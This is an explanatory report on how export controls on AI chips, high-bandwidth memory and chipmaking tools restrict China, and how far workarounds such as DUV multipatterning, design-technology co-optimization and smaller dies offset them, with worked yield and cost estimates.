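# How well chip controls on AI withstand technical workarounds

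## What the controls restrict and how chips are made

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan restrict China's access to the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, the stacked memory that supplies those chips with data, and the machines used to make them. The first restriction, in 2019, covered a single type of machine. In October 2022 the US government extended the policy to whole classes of chips and equipment, citing China's military modernisation, weapons design and surveillance, and it has revised the rules almost every year since. Chinese firms have responded by pushing older machines past their usual limits, connecting many weaker chips into large systems, stockpiling and smuggling parts, and training models with less computing power ("compute").

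In 2026, SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), is mass-producing chips with about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. That is roughly the density of N6, a process at Taiwan's TSMC that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the one kind of machine China has never been able to buy. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips and relies on SMIC to make them. Yet Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute this year as the American chip designer Nvidia. The gap is possible because compute depends not only on density but also on the other steps needed to turn silicon into a working AI chip, and on how many chips the factory can make.

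### From wafer to finished chip

A chip starts as a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. The factory, or fab, coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film called resist, and a lithography scanner projects a circuit pattern onto the film through a mask. A developer fluid washes away part of the film, and etching machines cut into the layer below where the film is gone. Other machines then deposit new material and polish it flat, and the cycle repeats. A leading chip needs dozens of patterned layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the wiring above them.

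The wavelength of a scanner's light largely determines how fine a line it can print in one exposure. DUV (deep ultraviolet) immersion scanners, which Chinese fabs have in large numbers, shine 193 nm light through a film of water. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light. Labels such as "7 nm" refer to a generation of the manufacturing process, called a process node, and don't necessarily match the size of anything on the chip.

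Saws then cut the wafer into dies. The logic die, which does an AI chip's arithmetic, can be no larger than about 850 mm², the largest area a scanner can expose at once. Some dies always have defects. The share that work is called the yield, and it falls as dies get larger because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect.

The logic die needs data to work on, so the maker places high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. HBM is a stack of ordinary memory (DRAM) dies, linked to the logic die by thousands of fine wires. Both sit on an interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon that carries the wiring. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package. Assembling these parts is the last step, called packaging, and a mistake there wastes all the good silicon in the package.

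Almost every step in chipmaking can serve as a chokepoint, meaning a stage with very few suppliers and no ready substitute. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, controls are an option because the United States and a small number of allies are the only producers of advanced chips and of many of the inputs. Suppliers and substitutes are much scarcer at some stages than at others.

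| Stage | Main suppliers | How hard it is to replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Hard at advanced nodes, where foundries tune their processes to these programs |
| Lithography | ASML alone for EUV; ASML and Nikon for DUV immersion | Hardest of all; an EUV scanner took ASML and its partners decades |
| Etching and deposition | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | Easier; Chinese makers such as AMEC already sell to Chinese fabs |
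| Inspection and measurement | KLA, Applied Materials, Hitachi High-Tech | Hard, and fabs need these tools to raise yield |
| Making logic dies | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | Depends on the tools above |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Hard for now; CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun volume production |
| Packaging | TSMC above all | Least dependent on restricted scanners |

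### The controls in order

SMIC ordered an EUV scanner from the Dutch company ASML in 2018. Under American pressure, the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019, and ASML has delivered no EUV machine to China since. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the block was meant to keep Chinese fabs from reaching the 2 and 3 nm nodes and "should, in principle" do so. The block was never likely to keep them from reaching 7 nm, because TSMC's first 7 nm process, in 2018, used only DUV scanners.

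The US government next placed Huawei on its Entity List, a register of foreign firms that suppliers may not sell to without a licence, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), that rule gives the US jurisdiction over any factory in the world that makes chips for Huawei with American technology, software or equipment. This includes TSMC, which uses all three.

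These measures applied to named companies, but on 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced rules for China as a whole in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). A chip needed a licence if it passed 4,800 on a measure of processing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The bureau reviews most such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refuses them unless the applicant shows a strong reason for an exception. The rules also cover chipmaking tools. Suppliers need a licence to equip any fab in China that makes logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nm or below, DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with 128 layers or more. Americans also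 need a licence to help such fabs in person. Chinese-owned fabs face a presumption of denial, while the bureau judges foreign-owned fabs case by case. It has since rewritten the DRAM test, after reports that CXMT had recalculated the size of its chips' features so that they fell outside the rule.

The United States could do little on its own to restrict chipmaking tools while ASML and Tokyo Electron remained free to sell them. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer DUV immersion scanners that September and added two older models a year later. A licensing rule is looser than a ban, and the Congressional Research Service notes that differences between the allies' controls remain. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to narrow them.

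Nvidia found a gap in the chip rules within weeks. It cut the link speed of its two restricted chips from 600 to 400 GB/s, left their arithmetic speed unchanged, and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the bureau therefore dropped link speed from the test. The revised test uses two measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the die. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022 and 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800 on a die of 814 mm², which gives a density of about 19. If Nvidia split the design into two smaller chips, each would have half the TPP and half the area, so the density would still be about 19. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest entry at a TPP of 4,800, or at 1,600 if its density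 reaches 5.92. The law firm Baker McKenzie interprets the change as a way to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with a larger number of small ones. For its next China model, the H20, Nvidia cut most of the arithmetic speed but kept fast memory.

*U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts four more far-reaching updates by the Commerce Department in the closing months of the Biden administration. The December 2024 update extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*). An HBM3 stack, at roughly 820 GB/s over about 120 mm², has close to 7. Exporters from the United States and close allies can use a conditional exception for memory below 3.3 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, 2025),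 but that helps only with old generations. Because the main suppliers are Korean, the update also relies on the foreign direct product rule to reach them. It also restricted tools for advanced packaging and tools used for both old and new nodes, and added 140 names to the Entity List.

The US then alternately tightened and loosened its controls. In May 2025 the bureau told makers of chip design software that they needed licences for China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. It restricted the H20 in the spring and approved sales in August, with 15% of the proceeds going to the US government. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

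The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law on 15 January 2026. The bureau now reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 and its AMD rival, the MI325X, fall below both limits. The conditions are strict on paper. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of every shipment. Only exports from the United States qualify, so applications to ship the same chips from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

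The latest change restricts remote access, which let Chinese companies use advanced chips without bringing them into China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), since 19 November 2026 a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for foundries to accept advanced designs from firms that the US government has not vetted.

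### Chip controls and tool controls

Limits on chips reduce the compute that Chinese companies can buy this year, while limits on chipmaking tools reduce what Chinese fabs will be able to make several years from now. Tool limits don't affect scanners already installed in those fabs, which can keep printing wafers for a decade or more. Tools are hard to smuggle because they are large, few in number and dependent on the maker's engineers. Chips are easier to smuggle because they are small and valuable, and customers can also use them remotely.

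*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that chip controls assume governments can verify who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting compute in the cloud or pooling weaker chips, but that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November 2026 rule is meant to address cloud rental. Performance density limits address pooling only for chips that American law reaches, so they don't restrict how many of its own chips Huawei connects.

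Answering public comments in 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said its tool controls were meant to require licences for "key gateway items" that Chinese firms need and cannot make at home. It conceded that the controls may give Chinese suppliers an opening. That concession feeds a dispute over chip sales. Some people in the US want to sell China more chips, on the theory that customers who can buy from Nvidia will not build up Huawei. Others reply that the sales fill the shortage the tool controls created. Much depends on whether Chinese AI companies buy American chips instead of Huawei's or in addition to them, and the second seems more likely while compute is scarce.

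### Counting compute in H100-equivalents

Chips differ in performance, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. To do this, they multiply the number of chips by the ratio of the chip's TPP to the H100's. Huawei's Ascend 950DT, its flagship for late 2026, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The H100's TPP is 15,800, so the ratio is 0.51, and one hundred thousand 950DTs count as about 51,000 H100-equivalents.

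Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 applies the same method to the two companies' total output. Huawei's 1.5 million Ascend chips come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million, because the average Nvidia chip is now equivalent to almost four H100s. In the same unit, the remote-access limit of 12,000,000 TPP is about 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so each one the bureau licenses for China adds about as much arithmetic capacity as two Ascend 950s.

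The unit measures only peak arithmetic. The 950DT counts as half an H100, but its memory bandwidth, 4,000 GB/s, is slightly higher than the H100's, and bandwidth matters more for some work. However, Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably fall further short of their peak in use than Nvidia's do.

### When a control binds

A control is binding if removing it would let the restricted party make or do noticeably more. It can be binding even while China makes progress. SMIC's 7 nm-class chips show that Chinese fabs can advance without EUV, but the EUV block is still binding if SMIC would be making noticeably better chips, or more of them, with the machines.

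Controls overlap, so one shortage tends to hide the effects of the others. Epoch AI thinks HBM limits Huawei's output in 2026. If so, a new EUV scanner would add almost no Ascend chips this year, even if a fab could use it immediately, and the EUV block would seem to have no effect. It would start to matter again once Chinese memory makers caught up. A control can also stop being the limit for political reasons. After Washington approved the H20 in 2025, the Chinese government raised security concerns about the chip, and a licence adds no compute if Beijing tells its companies not to buy. But Epoch AI observes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, which suggests that the chip controls do restrict the buyers themselves.

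Judging a workaround means asking whether Chinese firms can make the product at all, how many they can make, at what cost, and what AI work it can do. A workaround can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. Cutting open a single phone chip can show that SMIC prints lines of a given fineness, but not whether nine dies in ten work or only three. A factory can reach high volume at a cost that only a state would pay. Even careful readers of specification sheets can get the last question wrong. Huawei's 950PR has the same peak arithmetic performance as its sister chip, the 950DT, so the two count equally in H100-equivalents, but the 950PR uses slower memory because HBM is scarce. It is reasonably well suited to prefill, the stage in which a model reads a prompt, but much less so to decode, in which the model writes its answer and must repeatedly fetch its stored parameters from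 memory.

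## How older scanners print finer lines

A DUV immersion scanner can print lines no closer together than about 76 nm in one exposure. SMIC has no finer scanner, yet the tightest wires on its newest chips are 32.5 nm apart. It achieves this spacing with multipatterning, building one dense layer through several rounds of printing, deposition and etching. Optics limits how far multipatterning can go, but that limit is well below 32.5 nm, and fabs run into other problems before they reach it.

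### What one exposure can print

If the lines and gaps in a pattern are equally wide, each takes up half the pitch, the distance from one line to the next. The Rayleigh criterion, as ASML presents it, gives the smallest half-pitch a scanner can print:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the angle of the light, the mask and the resist, and it can't go below 0.25.

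That floor comes from diffraction. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and the finer the lines, the wider the beams spread. At least two beams must pass through the lens, because their interference forms the image of the lines. Engineers can print finer lines by tilting the light so that two neighbouring beams enter at opposite edges of the lens. Below a half-pitch of 0.25 × wavelength / NA, only one beam gets through even with tilted light, and the wafer receives uniform light instead of a pattern of lines.

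For a DUV immersion scanner, the wavelength is 193 nm and the NA is 1.35, so the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 35.7 nm, or a pitch of about 71.5 nm. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, an older model that now needs a Dutch export licence, prints a half-pitch of 38 nm, or a k1 of 0.27. It reaches 38 nm only with dipole illumination, which lights the mask from two opposite sides and sharpens lines running in one direction. Light from four sides can print both horizontal and vertical lines, but the half-pitch then rises to 40 nm.

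For an EUV scanner with a wavelength of 13.5 nm and an NA of 0.33, such as ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D*, the same calculation gives 10.2 nm, or a pitch of 20.5 nm. In practice, EUV falls further short of its theoretical limit than DUV does. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit-Guided Exploration of Design Rules and Manufacturing Options for Advanced Technology Nodes*, put the limit for one exposure at a pitch of 26 nm, a k1 of about 0.32. One reason is that each EUV photon carries 14 times the energy of a DUV photon, so a given dose of light contains far fewer photons, and chance variation in where they land roughens the lines.

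The table compares single exposures with self-aligned double patterning (SADP), which halves the printed pitch, and self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), which quarters it.

| Method | Scanner | Pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Pitch in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exposure | DUV immersion | 71.5 nm | 76–80 nm |
| SADP | DUV immersion | 35.7 nm | 38–40 nm |
| SAQP | DUV immersion | 17.9 nm | 19–20 nm |
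| One exposure | EUV, NA 0.33 | 20.5 nm | 26 nm |
| One exposure | EUV, NA 0.55 (the newest machines) | 12.3 nm | 16 nm |

Judged by pitch alone, SAQP on an older scanner outperforms a single exposure on a standard EUV machine. This is possible because the Rayleigh criterion limits how close together a single exposure can print lines, not how thin one line can be. A fab can trim a 40 nm line to 20 nm with plasma, but its neighbours will still be 80 nm away, centre to centre. Multipatterning adds lines in the space between them.

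### Splitting a layer between masks

The most direct method is litho-etch-litho-etch. To make lines 40 nm apart, a fab puts alternate lines on two masks, each with a pitch of 80 nm. It prints one mask and etches the pattern into a hard mask, a tough film beneath the resist. It then strips the resist, applies a fresh coat, prints the other mask with its lines midway between the existing ones, and etches again. The hard mask now holds both sets of lines, and a final etch transfers them to the layer below.

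In theory, three masks would reduce the pitch to about 27 nm and four to 20 nm. Real layouts are less regular than evenly spaced lines, so software has to assign shapes to masks, much like colouring a map, so that any two shapes too close for one exposure are on different masks. *Layout Decomposition for Quadruple Patterning Lithography and Beyond* (2014) shows a common arrangement of shapes that three masks cannot print and four can, with a third more processing steps. If the fab won't pay for another mask, the designer has to move the shapes.

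The method's main weakness is overlay error, the distance by which one exposure is misaligned with an earlier one. If the lines and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the later exposure lands 3.5 nm too far to the right, each new line has a gap of 23.5 nm on its left and only 16.5 nm on its right. Wires that are too close together can leak current or short out. Each extra mask adds its own overlay error.

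### Spacers

Spacer methods avoid this problem between neighbouring lines, because the fab prints the dense pattern only once and the thickness of a film fixes where the other lines go. SADP turns an 80 nm pitch into 40 nm as follows:

1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart. The fab trims them to a width of 20 nm and etches them into a sacrificial material. These temporary lines are the mandrels.
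2. Atomic layer deposition, which builds a film up one atomic layer at a time, coats everything with an even 20 nm of a different material.
3. A plasma etches straight down. It clears the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor between them, but leaves it standing on their side walls. The strips that remain are the spacers.
4. Another etch, with a chemistry that attacks only the mandrels, removes them. Each mandrel had two sides, so there are now twice as many lines, 40 nm apart.
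5. A last etch transfers the pattern to the layer below.

SAQP uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats steps 2 to 4, which reduces the pitch from 40 nm to 20 nm. To end with lines and gaps of 10 nm each, the fab must start with printed mandrels 30 nm wide and 50 nm apart, and use two spacer films, each 10 nm thick. The first round leaves 10 nm lines separated by 30 nm gaps. The second round adds a 10 nm spacer to both sides of each line. Removing the lines then leaves spacers 10 nm wide and 10 nm apart.

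SPIE's *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* describes a run that reduced a 90 nm pitch to 22.5 nm. The engineers made both sets of spacers from silicon dioxide and shaped them with a fluorine plasma. They removed one set of mandrels with an oxygen plasma and the other with a chlorine plasma, and cleaned the wafer with dilute hydrofluoric acid in between. Most of this work happens in deposition and etching machines, and very little in the scanner. Chen's *Feature-Selective Etching in SAQP for Sub-20 nm Patterning* (2020) reports that chipmakers were already using SAQP for DRAM and for the silicon fins of transistors.

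### Why the lines come out uneven

Different steps in SAQP set the widths of different gaps. Pflüger, Kline and colleagues (2019), in *Extracting Dimensional Parameters of Gratings Produced with Self-Aligned Multiple Patterning Using GISAXS*, trace each one to its source. Let P be the printed pitch, L the width of the printed mandrel, and s1 and s2 the thicknesses of the two films. Then:

- where a printed mandrel stood, the gap is L − 2 × s2
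- where a first spacer stood, the gap is s1
- in the space between printed mandrels, the gap is P − L − 2 × s1 − 2 × s2

With P = 80 nm, L = 30 nm and both films 10 nm thick, all the gaps are 10 nm. If the scanner prints the mandrels 3 nm too wide, the gaps repeat in the pattern 13, 10, 7, 10 nm. The 3 nm error makes the widest gap 6 nm wider than the narrowest, a defect engineers call pitch walking.

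In metal layers, the gaps usually become the wires and the second spacers become the insulation between them, so pitch walking produces wires of alternating width. In this example, the narrowest wire would have nearly twice the resistance of the widest. When the gaps separate fins, the etch cuts wide and narrow gaps to different depths, so the transistors vary. Alternating widths can also help identify the patterning method. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) interpret alternating widths of 21.5 and 24 nm in SMIC's tightest wires as consistent with SAQP.

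Semiconductor Digest reported that imec, a Belgian research centre, specified a line width of 7 nm with a variation of no more than 0.5 nm for pitches between 18 and 24 nm. Pflüger and colleagues deliberately varied the focus and exposure to produce gratings with different amounts of pitch walking at a final pitch of 32 nm, then measured them by scattering X-rays off the surface at a shallow angle. Their uncertainty was between 0.5 and 2 nm, so this experimental method could not reliably have detected an error at imec's limit. Fabs need to measure pitch walking to correct it, which is part of why inspection and measurement tools are also a chokepoint.

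### Cutting the lines

Spacers produce long, continuous lines that wrap around the ends of the mandrels in closed loops, but a logic circuit needs wires that start and stop. The fab therefore adds exposures with a cut mask, which removes unwanted stretches of line, or a block mask, which covers places where no wire should form. These exposures have the same 76 nm limit as any other, so the fab may have to divide closely spaced cuts among several masks. The lithography writer chentfred, in *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, counts three masks for an SAQP metal layer with bends, or four at worst.

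Overlay error matters again here because each cut has to land on the right line. With 10 nm lines at a 20 nm pitch, the ideal cut is 20 nm wide. It extends 5 nm past its own line on each side and stops 5 nm short of the neighbouring lines. At a 40 nm pitch, the margin would be 10 nm. The error that matters is edge placement error, the distance between where a feature's edge ends up and where the designer put it. Overlay error, line width errors and rough edges all contribute to it.

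Yang and colleagues simulated how such errors ruin a metal layer. They ran each candidate process 100 times with random variations in printing, mask position and film thickness, and rejected any run whose edges were off by more than 3 nm in one direction or 0.5 nm in the other. Runs also failed if a cut left metal connecting two wires, clipped a power line, or came within 8 nm of another cut, because the insulation between them might break down over time. A via, the vertical plug between layers, had to overlap its wire by at least 70%.

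ASML rates the overlay of the NXT:1980Di at 1.6 nm or better if all of a wafer's exposures use the same machine and the same wafer holder, and at 2.5 nm or better if they use different machines. According to AnandTech's *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*, ASML assumes that a 7 nm process can tolerate a total overlay error of 3.5 nm on the product and a 5 nm process only 2.4 nm. The older scanner is therefore good enough for 7 nm, but for 5 nm a fab would have to send each wafer back to the same machine every time, which makes production harder to schedule and still leaves little room for errors from other sources.

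Multipatterning also restricts what designers can draw. Film thickness fixes the width of many lines, so a designer cannot simply widen one wire. Dipole illumination favours straight lines in a single direction, so a signal that has to turn usually moves to another layer. Bends are possible, but chentfred's version keeps every wire on a fixed grid, and the two arms of an inner C-shaped wire must be at least 3.5 pitches apart. Cell placement matters too. *Self-Aligned Double Patterning Friendly Configuration for Standard Cell Library Considering Placement* (2014) describes wires at the border between two circuit blocks that have no mandrel nearby. A trim mask sets the edge of such a wire, so the wire's width changes if the mask shifts. The paper's remedy is to flip one of the blocks so that its mandrel sits at the border.

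### More transistors without finer lines

Transistor density depends on the size of standard cells, which are ready-made blocks, such as logic gates, that designers place in rows. Finer pitches make cells smaller, but engineers can also shrink a cell by removing parts of it. Changing the cell layout and the process together in this way is called design-technology co-optimization (DTCO).

One option is to use fewer fins, the thin upright ridges of silicon that carry current in a modern FinFET transistor. Early FinFET processes gave each transistor three or four fins, Ahmad and Wagner write, while the dense cells of TSMC's N6 and SMIC's newest process have two. Using fewer fins makes the cell shorter, but if nothing else changes, a transistor that goes from three fins to two loses a third of its current and switches more slowly. Taller fins can make up the loss, as SemiWiki notes, though they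 are more fragile and harder to etch at a tight pitch. TSMC also offers three-fin cells for the parts of a chip that limit its speed.

Contact over active gate places the metal plug that connects a transistor's gate to the wiring directly above the working part of the transistor. Designers used to put the plug off to one side, over insulation, where a small misplacement did little harm. The new position saves about 10% of the area, according to slides by Intel's Kaizad Mistry (2017), but the plug is then only a few nanometres from the contacts on either side of the gate, and touching one of them causes a short circuit. According to the chip analyst Dick James, Intel solved this by capping the gates with silicon nitride and the neighbouring contacts with silicon carbide, then etching in two steps so that opening one leaves the other sealed. This adds three process steps, according to MacSurfer's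 *IEDM 2017*.

A diffusion break is the gap that isolates one cell from the next. It used to be two gates wide, and a single diffusion break is one gate wide. This shrinks a two-input NAND gate, one of the most common cells, from four gate widths to three, while larger cells shrink proportionally less. Mistry puts the overall saving at about 20%. But a transistor's behaviour then depends more on what is next to it. The foundry has to control that effect and model it accurately for the design tools, which is harder for SMIC and Huawei without full access to American software.

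Together the contact and the diffusion break cut area to roughly 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 of its previous size, which allows 39% more transistors in the same space with no change in pitch. TechInsights' *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (2018) found that Intel's 10 nm process shrank the gate pitch from 70 to 54 nm and the tightest metal pitch from 52 to 36 nm. Those changes alone would raise density about 1.9 times, but the measured gain was 2.7 times, and the two DTCO techniques account for most of the difference. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* estimates that finer pitches alone would have raised density only 1.22 times on that later process. DTCO supplied most of the gain.

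These savings are limited because a transistor needs at least one fin, and a smaller cell still has to connect to everything around it. Yang and colleagues tested published sets of design rules on a suite of standard circuits. The most compact, a 3 nm-class set called GT3, produced circuits that were 13% smaller than those made with an expert's choice of rules, but 13% slower, and they used 80% more power. Another set, PKP3, had the best simulated manufacturing yield of those they compared, but the software could not finish wiring one of the largest circuits without breaking the rules. These results are all simulated, but they show why density is a poor guide to how well a chip will perform.

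### What TSMC and Intel managed without EUV

TSMC's DUV-only 7 nm process went into volume production in the second quarter of 2018. TSMC says the process set company records for how quickly defects fell and output rose. N7+, its first process with EUV, followed a year later and offered 15% to 20% more density, but TSMC (2019) reported that its yields were similar to those of the original. By then, multipatterning at 7 nm worked about as well as EUV on yield, the measure that matters most to a factory. TSMC had an interest in reporting similar yields, though its customers were also buying the chips in large numbers.

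Intel had much more trouble. It planned to ship its first 10 nm processors, roughly comparable in density to TSMC's 7 nm chips, in the second half of 2016. *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) reports that in July 2015 Intel moved volume production to late 2017, citing multipatterning, and later moved it to 2018 and then to 2019. On Intel's *INTC Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), the chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed defects from multipatterning, with "four, five, six layers of patterning to produce a feature" in some cases. He also conceded that Intel had been too ambitious in aiming to multiply density by 2.7, when other chipmakers typically aimed for 1.5 to 2.

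A difference of 4 nm in pitch may explain much of the contrast. TSMC kept its tightest wires at a pitch of about 40 nm, which SADP can print. Intel chose 36 nm, just below SADP's 38 nm limit, and so needed SAQP. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018* counts three SAQP layers in the process, and according to Cadence, a maker of chip design software, no logic process had used the method before. Intel also introduced cobalt wiring, contact over active gate and the single diffusion break at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay SAQP caused. Intel eventually made these chips in volume without EUV, and later sold a refined version of the process as Intel 7.

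SMIC's previous process had wires about 40 nm apart, like TSMC's. Its newest has them 32.5 nm apart, close enough to need SAQP, as Intel's did. SMIC can learn from how Intel solved its problems, but it can't buy every etching, deposition or inspection machine it wants, as Intel could.

Optical limits will not stop SMIC soon, because SAQP can take its present scanners down to a pitch of 19 or 20 nm. James, in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, expects that multipatterning could get the company to 5 nm and potentially to 3 nm, with lower yields and higher costs that Beijing might choose to bear. Dan Hutcheson of the chip analysis firm TechInsights, cited in Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips*, thinks China will eventually need EUV to stay competitive beyond 5 nm. The two views are compatible, because SMIC may be able to print chips that it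 cannot make competitively. The minimum pitch under the Rayleigh criterion does not depend on price or production volume.

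## What multipatterning costs in yield, time and money

Each extra round of patterning takes time, adds expense and can introduce more defects on the wafer. The defects probably matter most for AI chips, because their dies are much larger than those of phone chips.

### Scanner time and process steps

An immersion scanner can expose about 275 wafers an hour, according to SemiWiki. A standard EUV scanner manages about 170, or about 145 at the 85% average uptime given in Semiconductor Engineering's *What's next for EUV*. But an SAQP metal layer needs three or four exposures by chentfred's count, which cuts an immersion scanner's rate to 92 or 69 wafers an hour. On that layer, one EUV scanner therefore does the work of roughly 1.6 to 2.1 immersion scanners. Its higher price cancels out much of that advantage. In 2014, eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* expected a production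 EUV machine to cost $100 million to $120 million, twice as much as an immersion scanner.

The gap is wider over a whole chip. ASML's technology chief, Martin van den Brink, predicted in a 2014 keynote that a 7 nm chip would need 34 immersion lithography steps, or nine with EUV, according to a trade-press report quoted by witeken, dahorns and colleagues in the forum thread *Intel to introduce EUV in 2016*. At 34 exposures per wafer, an immersion scanner running nonstop would complete about eight wafers an hour. Van den Brink also told eeNews Europe that some layers would need as many as 13 passes. ASML was selling EUV machines, though, and Intel's Mark Bohr said at the time that 7 nm was "doable in my opinion without EUV". Four years later, TSMC made 7 nm chips without it.

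The gap is similar when all process steps are counted, not just exposures. imec (2018) compared ways of making a chip generation with metal lines 32 nm apart, almost exactly the spacing of SMIC's tightest wires. Using EUV only for the cuts and vias took about 60% fewer process steps than an all-immersion flow, and printing the lines with a single EUV exposure as well took about 80% fewer. There is no comparable public count for SMIC's process. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents its complete mask set, but only for subscribers.

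### Cost per wafer

Cost rises much less than the fivefold increase in steps. imec calculated that moving the cuts and vias to EUV would make a wafer 20% cheaper, and that moving the lines as well would save only a further 3.2%. On those numbers, an all-immersion wafer costs about 30% more than one that uses EUV for all three.

The difference is fairly small because EUV exposures are expensive too. The chip equipment maker Applied Materials estimates that each EUV loop costs about $70 per wafer to run, plus $350 million of equipment for every 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiAnalysis' *EUV Requirements Halved*. Spread over five years, the equipment adds about $58 per wafer, for a total of nearly $130.

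A 2023 SemiWiki article disputes that EUV is cheaper than DUV multipatterning. Using 2021 cost estimates, it finds that two rounds of DUV printing and etching cost much less than one EUV exposure, and that four rounds cost less than two EUV exposures. The two-round DUV process also uses about half as much energy as its EUV equivalent, and the four-round process uses just under 85% as much. The article adds that EUV also needs double patterning at the tightest pitches, so costs rise at advanced nodes with either method.

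These comparisons cover the patterning of individual layers but leave out the delays and defects of a longer process. They also fit some of SMIC's layers better than others. Ahmad and Wagner found second- and third-level wiring at pitches of 38 and 40 nm, which double patterning can print, so DUV may well be cheaper for those layers. The 32.5 nm layer is harder because it needs SAQP and several cut masks.

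The highest cost estimate for SMIC is also the weakest. The leaker Jukanlosreve said SMIC's "5 nm" chips cost 50% more than chips made with EUV, according to Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster*. A premium of a few tens of percent per wafer still seems plausible, but SMIC's cost per working chip depends much more on yield.

### Why large dies suffer most

If defects land on a wafer at random, the average number on a die is its area multiplied by the defect density, and the chance that a die has none is:

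yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

The table assumes 0.14 defects per square centimetre on a 300 mm wafer and allows for the partial dies lost around the edge. The phone die is Huawei's Kirin 9030, the first chip known to use SMIC's N+3 process.

| Die | Area | Yield | Whole dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 mm² | 82% | 449 | 369 |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 57% | 143 | 82 |
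| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 39% | 80 | 32 |

The same process ruins fewer than one in five phone dies but three in five of the largest AI dies. A process can therefore be good enough for a flagship phone but poor for data-centre chips.

The formula can underestimate the share of dies that can be sold, because designers often include spare cores, and a die with one bad core may still be saleable, perhaps as a slower product. It can also overestimate that share, because it doesn't account for dies that work but run too slowly or use too much power.

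Huawei's Ascend 950 uses smaller dies than the 910C, and Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives the Ascend 910B die as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 665 mm². The 910C joins two of these, while the 950 joins two dies of about 400 mm². Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, so SMIC's defects did not affect them, but the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC.

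At the assumed defect density, a wafer gives Huawei enough working dies for 16 of the older 910C chips or 41 of the newer 950 chips. Part of the increase comes from using less silicon in each chip, which makes the 950 weaker. It counts as 0.51 of an H100, while Epoch AI's production figures imply about 0.8 for the 910C. Even so, a wafer of 950 dies provides about 60% more peak compute than a wafer of 910C dies. This assumes the defect density of SMIC's newer N+3 process is no higher than that of the older N+2, which is generous to SMIC. But N+3's defect density could be nearly twice N+2's before the advantage disappeared.

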